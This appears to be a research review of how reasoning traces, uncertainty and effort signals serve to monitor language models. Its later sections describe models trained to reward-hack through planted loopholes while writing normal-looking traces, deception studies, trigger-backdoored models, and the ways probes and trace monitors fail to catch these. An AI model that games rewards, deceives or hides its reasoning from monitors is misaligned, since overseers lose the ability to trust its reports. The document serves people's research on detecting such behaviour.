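Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared activations with text at every step, using nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. Their method has three parts:

1. At the end of each step, the logit lens gives the probability of the correct answer's token. A probability above 0.3 counts as internal commitment.
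2. Software checks whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far.
3. The agreement score is the share of steps at which both checks give the same result.

Scores averaged 61.9% but varied widely. Qwen2.5-32B scored 4% on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 92% on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions.

Li and colleagues then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types.

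| Type | Pattern | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | A mismatch at which the answer's probability barely changes | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability changes sharply, but the text's answer doesn't | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | Activations and text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of mismatches ends without a correction in the text | 5.2% |
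| Premature convergence | Commitment comes at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

They define a confabulated step only by a mismatch and a change in probability of less than 0.02. They interpret these steps as text that a model writes after it has settled on its answer, but the definition doesn't require the model to have settled. Two invented traces for 17 × 24 show the difference.

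| Step | Has the text stated 408? | Probability of 408, trace A | Probability of 408, trace B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | No | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Both traces have an agreement score of 60%. Trace A commits at step 2, so step 3 fits the interpretation. In trace B, the lens never detects commitment, yet steps 4 and 5 count as confabulated.

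Cases like trace B may be common. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces that did not meet the study's test for premature convergence. In Gemma 3 27B, which compresses its output probabilities, every mismatch was a confabulated step and no trace converged prematurely. The 58% figure is therefore not the share of mismatches that occur after a model's answer is fixed.

The logit lens may miss commitment because it measures a prediction of the next token, and the token after a finished step usually begins another sentence. In one example from the study, the answer 16 had a probability of 0 after a step that derived the bound of 16. Its probability was 1 after the next step, which stated that the minimum was 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

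The agreement score is also measured against the correct answer instead of the model's own. If a model heads toward a wrong answer throughout, both checks can return "no" at every step, which counts as perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 78% on GPQA-Diamond, although in a separate test it answered none of 40 questions from that benchmark correctly.

### How well the checks support early commitment

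Li and colleagues compared the lens with two other ways of reading activations. A tuned lens, which adjusts each layer's activations before reading them, agreed with the original lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model decode it, agreed with the original lens on about 75% of steps. On nearly all the other steps, Patchscopes found the answer and the original lens did not.

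The researchers conclude that their agreement scores are lower bounds. But failing to detect when the model commits to an answer can raise the score as well as lower it. If the model has settled on the answer before it appears in the text, and the lens doesn't detect this, the activations and text will seem to agree when they don't.

They also report that the committed answer never changed during 1,704 confabulated steps, and take this as evidence that the model wasn't really checking its work. But the definition of a confabulated step nearly guarantees this result, since a change in the answer would have changed the probability too.

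More informative tests altered the traces. Researchers cut traces at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away. Part of this gain comes from how they chose the step, because they picked the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable. Accuracy was 4.5 to 10.3 points higher than with nearby cuts on four benchmarks with simple answers, but hardly different on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond.

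In another test, replacing the text of a confabulated step with text from an unrelated trace lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for a nearby or random step. Most single steps could therefore be replaced with little loss of accuracy, possibly because other steps contained the same information.

Finally, they changed the activations along the direction of the answer's token. In the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this switched the answer between right and wrong on 11 of 20 ProsQA problems. But they tried four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. A strength of 1 removes the component in that direction, while a strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. Some of the altered models only repeated fragments of words. Unlike Cox and colleagues, they did not test random directions for comparison, so it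 is hard to tell how much of the effect was general disruption.

Li and colleagues also found lower agreement where reasoning improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations. Without ProsQA, a set of planning problems, the correlation was 0.09, so the negative correlation comes mainly from that dataset.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues provide clearer evidence of early commitment because they predict the model's own final answer, right or wrong. Their probes combine the activations from all the tokens so far. A separate language model reads the same text and reports which answer, if any, the text has indicated. The probes, like the forced answers in the same study, predicted the final answer early for MMLU-Redux questions but not for GPQA-Diamond questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probes were far ahead of the separate model.

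The mismatch is measured by how differently the two accuracies change over a trace. It was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS, so the contrast between recall and reasoning questions is less clear in GPT-OSS.

An accurate early prediction also doesn't rule out an effect from later text. On a question about what a line of Python code prints, the probe gave one option a probability of about 90%. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 considered how Python 3 differs from Python 2, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

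Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of steps in the DeepSeek-R1 traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in the others. This is a smaller difference than they describe when they write that such moments occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in internal confidence. They also found no consistent order. Reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, but seemed to come first for GPT-OSS, and the results changed with the size of the time window. A "wait" in the text is therefore a poor guide to exactly when the model's answer shifts.

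### Steering uncertainty and confidence

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens that moved GPT-3.5 from low to high confidence in a final answer. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's activations represent the other paths it could take, and found that the activations can predict the distribution of answers the model might reach. They also found that a model was easier to steer at tokens where it was more uncertain, and concluded that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer.

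Some of that relationship follows from arithmetic. Suppose steering cuts the odds of an answer to a third of their original value. An answer with a probability of 50% falls to 25%, but one with 99% falls only to 97%. The same steering therefore changes the probability more when the model is uncertain, even if commitment has no special role.

*U-Space* (2026) divides uncertainty into four categories and estimates each at every token. When the researchers steered a model toward ambiguity during its reasoning, it became less confident in the targeted passage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence influences whether a model declines to answer, but the models it tested answered without reasoning.

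*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed causal evidence on confidence during reasoning. They studied sentences in which a model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. In about 87% of traces from three 32-billion-parameter models, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about six times on average.

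After each proposal, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then calculated the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings. Steering toward high confidence made a word such as "wait" 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to come next, and steering toward low confidence made it 36 to 42 points more likely. When they continued steering for the rest of the trace, accuracy changed little, but steering toward high confidence removed about four proposals and 1,300 tokens, and steering toward low confidence added almost five proposals and 2,500 tokens.

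This is good evidence that a state related to confidence influences when the model stops, but not that it determines which answer the model gives. The common measurements capture this state poorly. The model's stated confidence correlated only weakly with whether it stopped after a proposal (0.22 within traces, where the highest possible value was 0.57), and the entropy of the proposal sentence had no significant relationship with stopping.

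### Testing single steps

Bogdan and colleagues test whether a sentence matters by replacing it and letting the model finish. Simply comparing rollouts with and without the sentence can miss its effect, because the model may immediately write the same thing again. If "I'll convert this to decimal" is removed but the model then writes "Let's use decimal", the answers won't change. The researchers therefore count only replacements with a different meaning, which they identify using a numerical measure of sentence similarity.

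They also block the model's attention to a sentence and measure how the probabilities of later tokens change. Rollouts capture a sentence's total effect, including any change of plan, while blocking attention isolates its direct effect on text already written. Each method produces a map of which sentences depend on which, and the two maps had an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The maps differ partly because of sampling noise and partly because the methods measure different kinds of influence.

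These results come from problems that the 14-billion-parameter model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and the analysis stops once more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer. They show that some sentences change the outcome while it is still undecided. The study excluded easy questions, so the results are compatible with early commitment on them.

### Correct answers from invalid traces

A trace is valid if its steps lead to the answer. Validity is easier to check than faithfulness, but they are different properties. A model can faithfully write out a mistake it made, or write a flawless proof of an answer it had already copied from the prompt.

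In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems. Software generates each problem, so it can check every step of the solution. A trace is valid if it defines each quantity before using it, draws on the right quantities, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the requested quantity.

The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, correct answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. On problems with 23 operations, the model trained on correct traces solved 58.0%, and 31.6% of its correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces passed the format and arithmetic checks and failed only because they used the wrong quantities.

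Some of these answers were probably right by chance. All the numbers are remainders after division by 23, and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. The figures imply that about 60% of all the traces were invalid and that 30% of those still gave the right answer, so chance could explain up to half of these correct answers. A trace can also reach the right answer using the wrong quantity if that quantity happens to have the right value. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each has 21 salivary glands, so a trace that adds the manatees instead of the glands still gets the right total.

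Other models learned from damaged traces. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled 10% of the tokens in the training traces, the model still solved 60.1% of the 23-operation problems, but none of its traces was valid. Training on traces from other problems worked only for short problems. Accuracy was 82% over the whole training range but 20% at 15 operations. So a trace must contain something useful for the longer problems, but it doesn't have to be a valid argument. The researchers point out that their experiments don't measure faithfulness, and such small, specialized models may behave differently from large ones.

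### How much computation can go unwritten

Every measurement taken between tokens leaves out the computation inside a forward pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimate how long that computation can be. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform without producing readable text.

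Operations that can run in parallel don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because a computer can add four pairs, then two, then one. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. For a standard model with *L* layers, *D* activations per token and *T* tokens of text, depth grows roughly in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*). Longer texts therefore add little depth. The upper bound for Gemma 3 27B is 11,662 operations at its maximum text length, and doubling that length would add only 20.

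A model that passed its activations directly from one reasoning step to the next, instead of writing tokens, would have much greater depth. After 1,000 such steps, a model of similar size could have a depth of over 11 million. Measurements of the written text could then miss almost all of the reasoning.

DiffusionGemma produces text by revising many tokens at once over repeated passes. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the upper bound on its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

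Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule. Intermediate outputs count as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce them as human-understandable material and later changes to the model don't add new kinds of output or turn the tokens into a code for something else. Under this rule, no open reasoning model has an opaque serial depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its trace than the company's earlier models. They consider greater depth a possible cause, but the evidence is inconclusive.

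With a low depth, a long enough chain of computation has to pass through the tokens. People may still not understand those tokens, since the rule counts a trace as readable even if ordinary training has garbled it. A low depth also doesn't show how much of that depth a model uses. But it may help explain the difference between easy and hard questions, because a model can recall a fact within one forward pass, while a long calculation has to leave intermediate results in the text.

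### Useful without being faithful

A signal can be useful even if it doesn't follow the process that produces the answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as a probe was 95% confident, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. Stopping early this way only requires the probe to predict accurately.

The same argument can apply to the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when they had to write out their reasoning to do a task well. A trace can leave out a great deal and still contain the information a monitor needs. The argument is weaker when the model doesn't need the trace, because it can omit the relevant part without losing accuracy.

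A probe that correctly predicts answer B can help decide when the model should stop reasoning, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether the model derived B or copied it from the prompt. Predictions can also fail on unfamiliar problems. In experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, a correct answer was a reliable sign of a valid trace on problems like those in training, but not on longer ones.

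Even if low confidence predicts errors, showing that a less confident model would be more accurate requires causal evidence. When Cheng and colleagues lowered models' confidence to make them check more, the models wrote about 2,500 more tokens with little change in accuracy.

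## How well do these signals work for monitoring a running model?

Uncertainty signals are fairly useful for choosing among several attempts at a question and for stopping a model that has settled on an answer. They are less useful for flagging errors, because most flags are false alarms when errors are rare. One effort measure has detected cheating in models that researchers trained to cheat, but there is no good evidence yet that uncertainty or effort alone reveals deception.

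A monitor can flag answers that are probably wrong, decide when a model should stop or try again, and warn of harmful or dishonest behavior. A false alarm about an error wastes some of a reviewer's time, while stopping a model too early can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 2% of them wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 98 of the 980 right ones, so only 16 of the 114 flagged answers, about 14%, are wrong. The table shows the same monitor at other error rates.

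| Answers that are wrong | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

A monitor that does well on competition problems, where models often fail, may therefore raise too many false alarms on everyday questions. A second check on the flagged answers would help. If it had the same detection and false-alarm rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, 57% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the two checks together would catch only 64% of the errors. Two uncertainty measures on the same trace are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

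The monitor in this example is also better than most real ones. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of errors with 10% false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.93. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch only 57% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

### Tracking a trace with a particle filter

Earlier experiments predicted errors from the first 300 tokens of a trace, or from whether answer entropy ever rose. In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas instead updates an estimate after every step. A process reward model, a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps, scores each step. The method assumes the trace switches between three modes: normal progress, insight and backtracking.

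A particle filter infers the current mode from the scores. It maintains many guesses, called particles, and gives more weight to those under which the latest score was likely. Suppose 80% of the weight is on normal progress and 10% each is on insight and backtracking, and then the score drops sharply. If the probability of such a drop is 5% in normal progress, 2% in insight and 60% in backtracking, the new weights are 39%, 2% and 59%. Backtracking is now the most likely mode, but normal progress remains plausible.

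On GSM8K, the filter reached an AUROC of 0.850, comparable to strong baselines, so tracking modes doesn't clearly help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its main advantage is calibration, with an error of 0.111, compared with 0.305 for the average of the step scores and 0.311 for a moving average. A developer who had some answers with known correctness could probably close much of that gap by rescaling the simpler scores, though the filter needs no such answers while it runs.

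On average, the filter classified correctness with 12% of the steps remaining, without losing accuracy. This saving is modest, and it requires the reward model to grade every step. The signal also comes from those grades rather than from the monitored model's own uncertainty.

The filter assumes these three modes, so good predictions don't show that reasoning switches between them. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) and *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) look for switching states in a model's activations instead.

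### What closed models reveal

Many of the earlier measurements need token probabilities or activations, which companies often withhold from outside users. For *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested three closed models in spring 2026: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three returned summaries of their reasoning instead of the full trace. The researchers also report that commercial reasoning services did not provide probabilities for reasoning tokens.

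*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek let users retrieve probabilities for other output through the Chat Completions interface. Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, and interfaces change, so developers should check each provider's current documentation. A company that runs its own model can use any of these measurements.

When a service returns only the most likely tokens, *Certain but not Probable?* assigns all the remaining probability to a single "other" token. It describes the resulting entropy as a slight underestimate, but the error can be larger. If the listed tokens have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 10%, this method gives an entropy of 1.09 nats. If the remaining 10% is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the true entropy is 1.55 nats.

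Another workaround is to have an open model calculate probabilities for the closed model's text. As *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this measures the open model's uncertainty, which may differ from the closed model's if the two have different knowledge or styles.

Users can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model that wrongly answered D to a multiple-choice question, with a token entropy of zero. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.33 nats. If the model gave D a probability above 99.9%, five samples at the same settings would almost always agree, so the two measurements probably used different settings. The comparison therefore doesn't show that resampling detects uncertainty that token probabilities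 miss.

### Reading doubt from the text

Pandey and colleagues' method, SelfDoubt, needs only a trace or summary and the model's stated confidence in its answer. It counts hedging phrases, such as "maybe", and checking phrases, such as "let me check", and combines them in a ratio:

hedges / (checks + 1)

A trace with three hedges and no checks scores 3, and one with three hedges and two checks scores 1. A higher score means more unresolved doubt. The method builds a list of phrases for each model from 90 traces, without needing labels for which answers were right. It then puts the score and the model's stated confidence on a common scale and combines them.

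The researchers tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Four were open models with full traces, and three were the closed models with summaries. The table shows the average AUROC over all 21 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| SelfDoubt | 0.790 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.775 |
| Hedging ratio alone | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 |
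| Semantic entropy from 10 samples | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 |

SelfDoubt beat semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. It also scored higher than a simpler combination of trace length and stated confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). For the closed models, the simpler combination scored slightly higher (0.788 vs. 0.778), so counting hedges adds little when only a summary of the trace is available.

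Traces without any hedging were more informative. They made up 25% of the total, and 96.1% of their answers were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. Their share varied widely between models and was 53% for Claude but only 0.9% for Gemini. Gemini produced seven such traces, and four had right answers.

Pandey and colleagues also checked the 54 unhedged answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong. They concluded that only eight were clear errors, which would raise accuracy to 99.4%. However, they didn't check the answers marked right, so the audit could only raise the figure. They also counted 16 ambiguous cases as correct.

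One rule proposed for practical use accepts unhedged answers and those with a good combined score, and sends the rest for review. It accepted 71% of answers, of which 89.7% were right. These figures imply that the rule caught about 63% of the errors and flagged about 21% of the right answers. If only 2% of answers were wrong and these rates stayed the same, about 6% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

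The method depends on writing style, so a prompt that tells a model to sound confident could remove the hedges without making its answers more accurate. The researchers have not tested this, and their experiments used only multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing among several attempts

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DeepConf, a method that uses confidence to discard weak attempts while the model is still writing them. Its confidence measure resembles self-certainty but averages the surprisal of only the few most likely tokens. With four tokens, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a confidence of 3.46 nats, while probabilities of 25% each give 1.39.

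For each question, DeepConf works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete traces. DeepConf averages confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and records the lowest window in each trace.
2. It sets a threshold from these values. The strict version chooses a threshold that only the most confident 10% of the 16 traces meet, and the lenient version one that 90% meet.
3. The model writes more traces, and DeepConf stops each one as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
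4. The remaining traces vote, with more weight for more confident ones. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weight or the model has started 512 traces.

The window smooths out brief spikes in uncertainty at words such as "wait", so DeepConf stops a trace only after it has stayed uncertain for some time. The strict threshold is less stable because 10% of 16 traces is only one or two.

The table compares DeepConf with an ordinary majority vote among 512 complete traces.

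| Model | Benchmark | Majority vote | Strict | Tokens saved | Lenient | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 86.4% | 69% | 81.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% | 70.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 53% | 80.2% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 44% | 63.6% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% | 97.0% | 56% |
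| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% | 93.0% | 32% |

The reduction in tokens is large partly because the baseline uses so many. On AIME 2025, strict DeepConf still used about 1.6 million tokens per problem with GPT-OSS-120B, roughly as many as 78 complete traces. A single trace was right 91.8% of the time, so the extra computation raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Some of the reduction also comes from ending the vote once the answers agree, which the majority-vote baseline never does.

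In a separate test on complete traces, weighting votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Most of the gain came from keeping only the most confident 10% of traces. Such filtering can lower accuracy when a model is confidently wrong. With GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025, keeping the 10% of traces with the most confident endings reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%.

DeepConf can't work as an error alarm by itself, because its threshold is set relative to other attempts at the same question. The strict version rejects most traces whether the question is easy or hard. Think@n also compares attempts at one question, so it has the same limitation.

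A monitor can also choose between individual steps. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to estimate whether a step is true, then used it to select among candidate next steps. They score each candidate with a weighted average of the model's probability for the step and the probe's estimate. With equal weights, a step with a probability of 0.5 and a probe estimate of 0.8 scores 0.65, which ranks it above a step with a probability of 0.7 and a probe estimate of 0.4, which scores 0.55. The method needs access to activations, and it uses extra computation for the steps it rejects.

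### Deciding when to stop

Stopping rules apply within a single trace. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called CoDE-Stop. Whenever the model writes "Wait", the method forces an answer and takes the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence, *c*. It stops the trace under either of two conditions.

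The first is high confidence. The required level rises over the trace, but in the main experiments it goes only from 0.925 at the first check to 0.95 at the second and then stays there, so it is almost a fixed threshold.

The second is persistent instability. A check counts as unstable if 2*cᵢ* − *cᵢ*₋₁, which projects the latest change in confidence one step forward, is below 0.55. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives a projection of 0.50, which counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.65 gives 0.80, which doesn't. The method adds up the unstable checks, giving more weight to early ones, and stops when the total reaches a limit.

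The table compares CoDE-Stop with full traces and with DEER, an earlier method that uses only a fixed confidence threshold. The figures are averages over four benchmarks, and the token counts include the forced answers.

| Model | Full trace | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4%, 8,344 tokens | 77.4%, 6,294 | 76.9%, 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3%, 7,532 tokens | 79.6%, 4,684 | 78.1%, 4,287 |
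| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0%, 7,514 tokens | 64.2%, 6,292 | 63.3%, 5,848 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 73.2%, 5,729 tokens | 72.0%, 4,830 | 71.3%, 4,622 |

CoDE-Stop used 19% to 43% fewer tokens than full traces and lost 1.5 to 5.2 points of accuracy. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it used fewer tokens than DEER but was less accurate, so these results don't show which method is better at equal accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues say CoDE-Stop offers the better trade-off. A separate test at matched accuracy did favor CoDE-Stop, which spent fewer tokens on incorrect traces.

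The largest loss was on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 54.2%. DEER also lowered accuracy, to 56.0%. Forced answers on this benchmark improve gradually over a trace, so a rule that stops at an early confident answer can cut off reasoning that would have corrected it.

The instability score partly reflects trace length, because longer traces have more checks that can count as unstable. When the researchers rescaled the score to remove this effect, nearly all the token savings disappeared. Adding a 40-step limit to DEER also saved tokens, though fewer than CoDE-Stop did. On the AIME, Qwen3-4B's correct traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000.

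The limit is also hard to set outside a benchmark. Hosseini and colleagues tuned it on 40 competition questions, then scaled it by the average trace length on each benchmark. A service that receives a mix of easy and hard questions has no single average to use.

### Predicting harmful responses

A monitor needs a signal related to the behavior it is meant to warn about. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate, at every token of the prompt and trace, how likely the model's final response was to be harmful. They call the resulting curve a probe trajectory. A second classifier then uses features of the curve, such as its average, trend and final value.

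The study covers seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A probe that read only the latest token was unstable, and its estimate moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The researchers stabilized it by keeping the highest value so far of each feature it computes, which raised the average AUROC on the WildGuardTest test set from 0.720 to 0.925. As a baseline, other language models read the trace and predicted whether the response would be harmful, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.88.

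The probes were much less reliable on other data. Their AUROC was below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 combinations of four training sets, four test sets and seven models. In those 34 cases, using the shape of the curve raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. It added little where the probe already worked well.

Some of these probes had an AUROC below 0.5, which makes the gain look larger than it is. On the safety dataset Aegis, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, so it usually scored a harmless response as more harmful than a harmful one. The curve classifier reached 0.802, but reversing the probe's ranking would have given 0.693.

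Monitoring activations matters most when the text of the trace is misleading. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the trace looked safe but the response was harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe and the curve classifier each caught about 40% of these cases, with no significant difference between them. If 30 of 1,000 responses were like this and the rest were harmless, either method would catch about 12 and raise about 49 false alarms.

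The same approach worked less well for errors in mathematics, where the probe's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. The classifier came close to its best performance on these errors after only about 5% of the trace, which suggests it may partly detect hard problems. Predictions of harm, by contrast, kept improving as the trace continued.

The curve's final value was the most useful feature for harm, while the amount it fluctuated was the most useful for errors. A probe trained to detect one kind of behavior may therefore be of little use for detecting another. Chrabąszcz and colleagues didn't test deception, and their harm labels came from another classifier rather than from people. Their probes measure a concept that the researchers chose in advance, so the results aren't evidence that uncertainty alone can warn of harm.

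### Can uncertainty or effort reveal misconduct?

The best evidence for an effort measure comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) propose a test called TRACE. They assume that cheating takes less effort than solving the problem, so a cheating model should be able to earn the reward early in its trace.

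TRACE cuts the trace at several points, forces an answer at each, and measures how often the answers earn the reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward rate against the fraction of the trace kept. With cuts at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace, a cheating model might earn the reward 60%, 90%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the time, for a score of 0.93. An honest model might earn it 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the time, for a score of 0.33. TRACE flags responses that score above the model's average from before reinforcement learning.

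The researchers trained models on problems with planted loopholes. One loophole was that the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. Another was that the grader accepted any negative number. The models learned to use the loopholes while writing traces that looked like ordinary solutions.

TRACE detected cheating by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the traces. On programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1. TRACE's programming score is harder to interpret, because flagging every response would also give an F1 of at least 0.6 if 43% or more of the responses involved cheating. Trace length didn't distinguish the cheating model from the honest one.

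A high TRACE score doesn't prove that a model cheated, because the score also rises when a model commits early on an easy question or overthinks. Wang and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable for questions a model can guess or answer without a reasoning trace. TRACE also needs the reward function and a version of the model that doesn't yet cheat, so it suits developers checking a training run better than users monitoring a finished model. It is an open question whether layer-based measures such as the deep-thinking ratio could detect cheating.

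The results are less encouraging for deception. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) studied responses to scenarios that gave models a motive to mislead but didn't instruct them to lie. Another language model labeled the deceptive responses. For Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, average token probability was a weaker sign of deception than the models' own ratings of how likely their answers were to be true. Low ratings detected deception with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88. Token probability did better for GPT-OSS-20B on one benchmark, but that result is based on only 33 deceptive responses.

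The ratings are a form of stated confidence that comes from asking a model directly how likely an answer is to be true, and the model could answer that question dishonestly too. The ratings also failed on some models that researchers had trained to give false answers whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared. One version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose trigger was a female name, rated its false answers as 87% likely to be true on average. Both its ratings and its token probabilities did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56.

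## What happens to the signals when models are trained on them?

Rewarding a model for falling uncertainty can make its traces much shorter without lowering accuracy. But *ETR* and *ERR+*, two recent papers that propose such rewards, did not test whether falling uncertainty still predicts a correct answer after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning also lowers uncertainty, on wrong answers as well as right ones, so an uncertainty threshold chosen for one version of a model may not work for the next.

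### How a rewarded measure loses its meaning

Low entropy can predict correctness because models tend to be more certain when they are right. If training rewards low entropy, a model can earn the reward by solving problems better, or just by becoming more certain of whatever answer it already favors. In the second case, entropy falls without any gain in accuracy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target.

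He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how this happens when agreement is the only reward. The model answers a question many times, and each response earns a reward if it gives the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of *p*, the best policy for this reward raises it to

*p* · *e*^(1/β) / (*p* · *e*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

β sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 60% would rise to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, whether or not it is right. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that it still converges on the model's initial most common answer, provided that answer stays the most common and its probability keeps rising.

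When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with an agreement reward, its accuracy on competition mathematics at first rose about as much as it did with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the agreement reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings found, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. With rewards for low next-token entropy, the model instead learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

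They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for giving its own responses a high probability. Training changed whether the model's default answer was right on only 3 of the problems. This kind of reward can still help if a model's most probable answers are mostly right, which may be why *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that a similar reward improved reasoning.

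### Entropy Trend Reward

*ETR*, published in April 2026, combines an entropy reward with a reward for correct answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Software splits the trace at blank lines and measures the next-token entropy *Hₜ* at each step *t*.
2. The drop at each step is Δₜ = *Hₜ*₋₁ − *Hₜ*, which is negative if entropy rises.
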